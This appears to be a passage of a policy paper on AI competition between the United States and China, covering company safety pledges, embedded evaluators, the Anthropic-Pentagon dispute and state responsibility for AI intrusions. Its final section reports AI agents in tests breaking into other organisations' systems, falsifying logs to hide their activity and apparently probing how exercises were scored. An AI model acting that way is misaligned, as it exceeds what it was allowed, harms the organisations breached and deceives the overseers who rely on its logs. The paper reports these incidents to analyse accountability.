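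OpenAI had other reasons to stop, though. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and regulators and prosecutors were paying attention. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". A developer worried only about lawsuits would also have paused. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI feared what its models might do, but very little evidence of whether the United States would use a reliable model against China.

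Beijing also had to take OpenAI's word for most of this. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The steps did not bind OpenAI for long either. The August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI would decide when it had enough safeguards to resume training in the autumn. It can also release a shelved model whenever it chooses.

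Even so, a pause has an advantage over a promise, because it slows the project whatever the company's motive. If Chinese developers are six months behind, a genuine two-month pause closes a third of the gap. A government considering sabotage can then wait a little longer.

### Letting evaluators in

Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit outside evaluators come closest to tying the companies' hands. Evaluators with inside access are more likely to notice when a company breaks its other promises, which raises d in the formula.

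Anthropic moved first. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had offices and equipment at the company. Their access to internal systems is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so METR seems to have gained some freedom to publish by bargaining.

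Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. Those on the lowest of its three levels of access need its approval to publish. The first one it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

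OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

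Apollo Research, one of the four, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The programme does fall short of the pledge, but an evaluator who can report that OpenAI refused to answer still tells the public more than OpenAI's own statements would.

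A Chinese official can read the published reports but cannot send anyone to check them. Evaluators such as METR look for unsafe models and careless practices, but they don't examine whether the Pentagon has a use for the models. Officials who saw DeepMind as part of American power might see METR the same way.

| Act in 2026 | What it cost the company | What a rival state could see | How easily the company could reverse it |
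|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause | Some trust | The full text of both versions | The board can amend the policy at any time |
| Amodei calls for a slower pace | Possibly nothing overall | Everything he wrote, but no change in the pace of training | He can change his mind |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | Lost time and delayed sales | OpenAI's own account and press reports | OpenAI decides when to resume training and can still release the model |
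| Both companies admit evaluators | Staff time, and the risk of leaks and bad publicity | Published reports, after redactions | They can narrow the terms or let the agreements lapse |

### Two messages from one country

President Trump, meanwhile, vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI and said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But in the same month his government agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded in his second essay.

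Trump's statements and the executives' are technically compatible, since he was describing what the government would require and they were describing what they might choose to do. If both are sincere, Beijing should infer that any American slowdown is voluntary and will last only as long as the companies can sustain it.

Fearon's distinction helps show how much weight each message deserves. Trump gave up little by making his remarks, which pleased many investors, whereas OpenAI gave up time and revenue by pausing. OpenAI's pauses are therefore better evidence of what was happening in its laboratories in September, while Trump's remarks are better evidence of what would happen if the United States began to lose its lead because of caution. He could then press the companies to speed up and would have no wish to defend their restraint.

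The public disagreement between American AI companies and their government is probably real. A government using the companies' promises to hide that it is racing would have little reason to contradict them in public. Chinese officials might still suspect a deception, because they may find it hard to believe that large American firms would openly disagree with the president on national strategy. A real disagreement would also mean that nobody in the United States can promise restraint for the whole country.

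A cautious government in Beijing would plan for American progress to continue. It could still take the companies' fear of accidents seriously, because they have made sacrifices to act on it. China has its own reasons to fear an AI system that escapes control, so their shared fear is a more promising basis for talks than the hope that American companies will stop voluntarily.

### What could make a company's promise hold

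A company's managers cannot bind their successors any more than a president can, and a company's leadership can change faster. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and agreed to take him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then lost their seats. Employees can also leave to start a competitor, as OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

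A company also cannot bind its rivals. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That help could be a penalty for racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's racing game shows how large it would have to be. In their numbers, a developer gains 1 by racing rather than holding back if the other developer holds back, and 2 if the other races. A penalty of more than 1 therefore makes it worthwhile to hold back if the other developer does the same. A penalty of more than 2 makes it worthwhile whatever the other does, so a developer no longer has to trust its competitor.

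The simplest way to impose such a penalty is by law, because a law covers every company in the country and still applies after a change of management. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic also wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, so the law does not make its Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding. Amodei's proposed federal law would go further, with compulsory evaluators and limits on speed. Congress could repeal it, but only by a public vote, which would give Beijing more warning than a company board's decision.

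Companies could also sign contracts with one another, or put up a bond that they would forfeit for breaking a promise. This would be a private version of Patell and Guest's escrow, and a reducible cost in Quek's terms. For the company that gains 60 by cheating, loses 30 if others find out, and faces a 0.9 chance of detection, a bond of B would deter cheating if 0.9 × (30 + B) > 60, so B must be more than about 37. The bond would therefore have to be larger than all the other damage the company expected to suffer. The $1 million that Washington may demand from companies in its new hacking programme would be a trivial sum for a frontier developer.

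A bond or a fine also requires someone to decide when a company has broken its promise. Evaluators could do this if the company could not choose which staff they met or block what they published, and if their income did not depend on its goodwill. Sofi points out that the specialists who check models for weapons risks inside these companies currently answer only to management, which can overrule or dismiss them.

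Antitrust law is an obstacle to some of these contracts. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly delayed their products could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under voluntary agreements sponsored by the executive branch. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But a president who opposes slowing AI development is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

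An exemption would only allow American developers to slow down together. They would still worry about Chinese companies, so Amodei proposes keeping the best chips out of China while the Americans slow down. American companies may not agree to slow down without those restrictions, but the restrictions would also give Beijing reason to see the arrangement as a way to protect the American lead.

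## Can a government make threats with AI that a company controls?

A threat is credible only if the government will be able to carry it out when it needs to. Wohlstetter worried that an enemy might destroy the means of doing so before the government could use them, but he did not have to consider whether a bomber's manufacturer would object to the mission. Companies that supply AI, satellite links or data storage can object, because they sell a service and set terms for its use.

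How far a company's refusal weakens a threat depends on whether the government has a substitute. Let g be the chance that the government decides to retaliate, v the chance that the company refuses to help, and s the chance that a substitute is ready in time. If the government cannot retaliate without the service or a substitute, the aggressor faces retaliation with probability

p = g × (1 − v(1 − s))

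Suppose g is 0.7 and v is 0.5. Without a substitute, p is 0.35. With a substitute that is 80 per cent likely to be ready, p is 0.63. In George's formula, a threat deters an aggressor whose losses would only equal its gains if the aggressor believes p is above 0.5, so in this example the threat works only with the substitute. Most military threats depend less on any one service, since a missile can fly without a language model. The formula fits best where AI is the means of attack, as with models that break into software.

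### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. Russian hackers had just disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection near the coast and did no damage.

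Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian attack in September 2022. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had not been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it because he feared the attack could lead to nuclear war. Musk later said he would have complied if President Biden had ordered him to. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian advance near Kherson that same month, which SpaceX disputed.

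No other network could offer Ukraine so many small, cheap, fast terminals, so s was close to zero for most purposes. It was higher for the raid, since Ukrainian sea drones attacked the fleet at Sevastopol at the end of October. Starlink kept working across most of the front. In June 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy several hundred terminals for Ukraine, under a deal that let the Pentagon decide where in the country they worked, according to the New York Times. The veto over those terminals passed from Musk to Washington, and Ukraine never held it.

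### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, after a review supported parts of the report, the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry.

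Unit 8200 lost a supplier but probably very little capability. According to the Guardian, it had moved the data out within days of the August report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official said the withdrawal did no operational harm. An official would have reason to say so even if it were false, but the quick move makes the claim believable. Israel had also prepared for suppliers to refuse service. Its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly forbids them from cutting the government off, even if it breaks their terms of service.

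Microsoft said it reviewed its own business records and did not look at the customer's data. It learned only from journalists how an army was using its service, so its veto came years after the use began.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out these undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

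On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

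Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later backed away from that ban and told the court that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

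The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk Congress had in mind, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

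On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

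The Pentagon had substitutes, but it took more than seven months to switch to them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Trump's order. Claude ran inside Maven, a system operated by the contractor Palantir that sorts intelligence and helps identify targets. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* credits Claude with allowing American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, though nobody knows how many they would have struck without it. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. By then the Pentagon had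 contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar has an interest in saying so because his company sells Maven, though he may well be right about October. But a rival deciding whether to risk a war in March would have cared about what the Pentagon could do then, and the Pentagon evidently did not think it could do without Claude.

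The Pentagon could keep using Claude during the dispute because it had the model in its own systems. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic's limits on use existed only in the contract. Musk, by contrast, controlled the satellites and could decide hour by hour where Starlink worked.

Anthropic could still affect a future operation in two ways. It could decline to supply the next model, leaving the Pentagon with one that fell further behind each month. It could also train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it, which the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear. The government's lawyers argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the military to evaluate, according to Fortune (2026). But the Pentagon does test each Claude model before using it. The government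 also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI of its kind, so buying from OpenAI instead would not resolve a concern about opacity.

The best argument for the Pentagon's position, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that commanders face uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The two published limits created little uncertainty, because a planner could use something else for those tasks. Limits that the company could change or interpret during a war would create more. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, claimed that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception. An air defence crew with minutes to act could not wait for that call, even if the company always agreed.

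Seventeen former national security officials warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards and could leave the government without access to the best models, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government seemed reluctant to give up that access. While Hegseth was calling Anthropic a danger, other agencies, including the National Security Agency, were starting to use its Mythos model to find flaws in software. But the Pentagon did not soften its public position, and Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

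### How a government can take control

The easiest method is a contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. When several developers compete, at least one will usually accept. A contract can also require the developer to install a copy of the model on government computers, so that the company can't suddenly cut off access. But a company can decline to sign, and it has no obligation to offer its best model.

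The Defense Production Act goes further, since it lets the president require companies to accept military orders and fill them before others. It also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

Nobody has tested in court whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its limits. The regulations allow a company to reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a version of Claude retrained for autonomous weapons was a product it did not make, and that its usage policy was one of its usual terms. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract. That answer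 is fairly strong if the limits exist only in the contract, but much weaker if the model itself has been trained to refuse.

Licensing gives a government power to stop a company but does not supply the government with anything. The United States does not require a licence to build or release an AI model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June 2026 executive order that rejected licensing and asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, because it believed users could get around the safeguards. The essay concludes that officials, developers and cloud companies were improvising, and that nobody had settled who had the authority to decide.

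Partial nationalisation can give a government very different degrees of control. In 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without a seat on its board, which gave it little control. In the same year it received a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in a frontier developer could give the government a veto over decisions about releasing models or supplying them to the military, and would cost far less than buying the company.

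Full nationalisation would almost certainly need an act of Congress. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate the owners of property it takes. Anthropic, only one of several developers, listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion. That is more than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year.

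| Means | Can it secure a model for military use? | Can it stop a project? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Yes, on agreed terms | No | The company can decline |
| Defense Production Act | Probably, for a model the company already sells | Not its purpose | It may not cover changes to the model |
| Licensing | No | Yes | Congress has created no licence |
| Golden share | If its terms cover supply | If its terms include a veto | The owners have to agree |
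| Full nationalisation | Yes | Yes | Legislation, compensation and the loss of staff |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. The Cairo Review's essay predicts slower steps, in which the government first demands information, then sets conditions for release, and then builds its own operations around the companies' models. It predicts seizure only if those steps fail or a crisis occurs. This second forecast seems better because the intermediate steps give the Pentagon most of what it wants while investors pay for the data centres.

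### How China controls its developers

The Chinese government has little need to own the country's AI developers. It can approve or block public AI services, direct computing power and state contracts to favoured companies, and give instructions through Communist Party committees inside them. Developers must also assist the state, partly under a 2017 intelligence law. State investors have bought 1 per cent stakes, which came with a board seat, in subsidiaries of internet companies such as ByteDance. The Cairo Review's essay calls this "state steering".

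China differs from the United States mainly in how little a company can do when it disagrees with the government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the regulators halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. In the United States, Anthropic criticised the government, sued it, won one of two cases and sold its shares to the public within nine months of the ban.

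Beijing therefore has less reason to fear a refusal, and its v is close to zero. But the Cairo Review's essay argues that heavy control could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs who make Chinese models competitive. It cites Beijing's policy documents, which emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, as evidence that Beijing knows this.

The essay also goes too far in saying that American models are already in use in war while there is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work. A senior US official told Reuters in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was supporting China's military, although he released little evidence. Outsiders know less about such ties in China, partly because Chinese developers cannot sue the defence ministry and put their emails with it on the court record.

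### Would government ownership restore the theory's assumptions?

If the US government owned the frontier AI developers, it would hold the weapon, decide on its use and speak for it, as it does with nuclear weapons. Rivals assessing an American threat would no longer have to consider whether a company might refuse to take part, or compare a chief executive's essays with the president's remarks. A foreign government that wanted American restraint could negotiate with someone able to deliver it. If a rival threatened sabotage, the US government would both decide how to respond and bear the loss.

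Government ownership would leave other gaps. The models would still need chips from Taiwan, and most of their users would still be civilians. The models would also still make errors and refuse some requests because of their training, since the military understands the inside of a neural network no better than Anthropic does. Allies would gain nothing, because if Washington had owned Starlink in 2022, Ukraine would have needed President Biden's consent instead of Musk's. Governments withdraw services too. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on it.

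A takeover could also make the race more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a national project to look like a bid for dominance, and according to the Cairo Review essay, each side tends to read the other's modest controls as militarisation. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let private values override its security demands. American analysts often treat Chinese developers as effectively nationalised. If one government seized a developer, it would confirm the other's suspicions and give the other a reason to do the same.

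The dispute best illustrates the objection that nationalisation would concentrate power. Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans. If the developer were nationalised, the people who could refuse would work for the officials who wanted the surveillance. Courts and Congress could still object, but they would probably learn of the surveillance later than a supplier would.

Some skilled employees would leave. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Many of them could find work abroad or start companies, and secrecy rules would stop those who stayed from publishing much of what they learned. Foreign customers would also have reason to leave. The Cairo Review's essay argues that restrictions like the one on Fable 5 already make Chinese models with freely available weights more attractive,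 because Washington cannot cut off access to them.

A government with a working copy of a model and a contract that permits its use has most of what owning the company would add to its ability to make threats. The Pentagon had a copy in February 2026 and used it to fight a war while its lawyers argued about the contract. Ownership adds more to a government's ability to restrain AI development, because a government that only has a copy can't stop the company from training the next model. A licensing law could let the government stop that training without giving it control over the company's engineers, its customers or every use of its models.

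### A veto that reassures

If a company's veto makes American retaliation less certain, it also makes an American attack less certain, which the Pentagon's complaint leaves out. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning about wars started out of fear, anything that visibly slows the United States down could make both sides safer. A supplier that Washington cannot overrule would also provide the kind of assurance Patell and Guest looked for, because an aggressive government would not accept such a supplier.

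Musk's refusal near Crimea comes closest to this. He said he wanted to prevent escalation, and Moscow could see that part of Ukraine's arsenal depended on a man who worried about Russian red lines. But when Ukraine attacked the same fleet a few weeks later, Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Musk's refusal may not have prevented any escalation, but it did stop a Ukrainian operation. He was also not accountable to the people who would have suffered if he had judged wrongly.

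Anthropic's veto would have reassured China very little. One of its two limits protected only Americans. The other covered weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which worry Beijing more. The limits did not keep Claude out of the war with Iran. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. When Google let its contract for an early version of Maven lapse in 2019 after its employees protested, Palantir took over the work.

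A company's veto can reassure a rival only if the government has no substitute for the company's AI and the rival can see that the company would refuse. Several developers could deny the government a substitute by adopting the same limit, but this would give the government a stronger motive to take control of them. The limit would also need to block a first strike while allowing retaliation, or it would weaken deterrence as much as it reassured the rival. A usage policy can state this distinction, but a model asked to find a way into a foreign power grid would have to rely on its user's account of who had attacked first.

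## Who answers when a company's AI breaks into another country's systems?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The agent was an unreleased model searching for answers during a test. OpenAI says the intrusion was an accident and exposed no personal health records.

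The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had thought of it as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.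 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays within the Australian government too.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a larger incident in July made it search its records. Nearly 700 of its agents broke into the American company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, which investigated afterwards, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to its incident report.

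Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, though it told the Australian inquiry that it had found no breaches of Australian government websites. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to run about 7,000 specialised chips that searched some 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. It had also begun monitoring training in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours.

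### When a state answers for a company

Australia, a close ally of the United States, treated the breach as a matter between itself and OpenAI. A less friendly government might have blamed the US government. To win a legal claim, that government would have to show that the intrusion counted as American conduct and that it broke an obligation the United States owed.

In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules for when conduct counts as a state's own. A state answers for its officials and armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. It also answers for a private company that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. Iran adopted such conduct in 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran.

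The International Court of Justice requires a high degree of control before it holds a state responsible for a private group's actions. In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court ruled in 1986 that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' crimes against civilians, because it had not directed the operations in which those crimes took place. Washington has far less control over OpenAI's tests than it had over the contras. Buying a stake in OpenAI would not by itself make the United States responsible for the company's conduct, since the International Law Commission treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the government uses its control to bring about the conduct.

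A state can also be at fault for failing to prevent harm by others, under its duty of due diligence. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and did not warn the ships. In an earlier case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged farms across the American border. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and ordered controls on the smelter, although no Canadian official had told its owners to pollute.

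A state that makes reasonable efforts to prevent harm meets its duty of due diligence, even if harm occurs anyway. Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. The UN expert group said in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but it called this a voluntary norm. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal obligation.

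Neither rule was written for an intrusion that no human ordered. The rule on control applies when a government directs or controls the person who acts, but in the Medicare case nobody gave the order, even inside OpenAI. An Australian court could still hold the company responsible for running the test carelessly, but that would not show that its government had instructed it. Due diligence applies when a state knew of a danger and let it continue. Washington presumably knew nothing of the Medicare intrusion in June, since OpenAI itself did not.

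That excuse weakens with each incident. After more than 100 notifications, the US government knows that agents being tested on American computers sometimes escape. If it still requires nothing of developers, the next victim can argue that the harm was foreseeable and that reasonable precautions were available.

The victim would also have to show that the intrusion broke international law, which does not generally prohibit spying. Britain has argued since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty against entering another state's networks, while France holds that an intrusion alone can violate sovereignty. Opening health statistics may therefore have broken no international rule, but shutting down a hospital almost certainly would break one if the conduct counted as a state's.

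### The rule for outer space

States took a different approach to private companies in space. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments. The United States, where AT&T had already paid for a communications satellite, wanted to allow companies too. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was the compromise. Companies may operate in space, but each state bears "international responsibility" for its national activities there, whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. The state must also authorise and continually supervise the private activities. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object must also pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even without proof of fault.

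China has invoked Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty over an American company's satellites. In December 2021 it complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice manoeuvred to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and it reminded other members that states are responsible for what their companies do in space. Under that rule, China did not need to show that the US government had directed the satellites. The United States replied that the satellites had not come close enough to require an emergency warning.

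| Who runs the agent that breaks in | Does the United States answer under the general rules? | Would it answer under a rule like Article VI? |
|---|---|---|
| The American military | Yes, probably even if the agent exceeds its orders | Yes |
| A company carrying out a government operation | Yes, if the intrusion is part of what the government directed | Yes |
| A company testing its own model | Only for its own failure to take reasonable care | Yes |
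| A foreign criminal using a stolen copy | Only for its own failure to take reasonable care | Probably not, since this is hardly an American activity |

A similar treaty for AI would make the US government answer for AI companies' mistakes, giving it a strong reason to license and inspect those companies, as it does with rocket launches. But the treaty would be much harder to negotiate. Governments accepted Article VI when there was almost no private space industry to object. Launches are also rare and visible to everyone, whereas companies and their customers run vast numbers of AI agents at any moment, so a government could not approve each task. It could instead license the developer and its safeguards, much as regulators license airlines.

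### An American agent in a Chinese network

Suppose an American developer's AI agent, looking for answers to a test, enters the network of a power company in southern China. Chinese engineers find altered logs and see commands arriving from an American cloud company's machines faster than people could type. When American officials found the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon in US utilities, they concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. Beijing could easily conclude that US Cyber Command was doing the same. The agent may also have opened files that would not interest a spy, which would suggest an accident, but the engineers would need time to notice.

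If Beijing complains, the White House can ask its own agencies, probably within hours, whether they are responsible. It would also have to check the private hacking operations that President Trump authorised in August. Those may target only foreign criminals, but they make it harder to claim that no American company would enter a foreign network with Washington's approval. If none of these explains the intrusion, it could have come from any of a dozen or so developers, one of their customers, or a criminal renting American computers. Most of the evidence would be in company records, and the company concerned might not know to look. OpenAI took 48 hours to warn the victim in its best reported case. It took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents in the Hugging Face case, and at least six weeks to discover the Medicare breach.

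Until then, Washington can say only that it ordered nothing, and a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same. Let a be the chance that Beijing initially gives to an accident, x the chance that it would receive a particular piece of evidence after an accident, and y the chance that it would receive the same evidence after a deliberate attack. Its new estimate is

ax / (ax + (1 − a)y)

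Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion was an accident. If Washington would always deny involvement after an accident, and nine times in ten after a deliberate attack, a denial raises Beijing's estimate only to about 22 per cent. If the developer can instead supply detailed logs of the test, and a deliberate attacker could forge convincing ones only one time in ten, the estimate rises to about 71 per cent. The logs are more credible than the denial because they are harder to fake, but they belong to the company. Its lawyers may not want to hand over evidence for a lawsuit, and its engineers may not want Beijing to learn how the model works.

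A rule like Article VI would remove part of this problem. The United States would owe China compensation even if the intrusion was an accident, so it could not avoid paying by blaming the AI agent. But China would still have to decide whether it was under attack, and if it feared a blackout, it might not wait to examine the logs.

If instead a Chinese developer's agent accidentally entered an American utility's systems, Beijing might learn the truth sooner, because it could order the company to hand over its records. But Washington would be less likely to believe Beijing's explanation, because the more control a government has over its companies, the less plausible it is that they acted without its knowledge.

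### The incident channel

The United States proposed an AI incident warning system to China before either country had an incident of this kind to explain to the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea with Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and hold a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one refers to AI.

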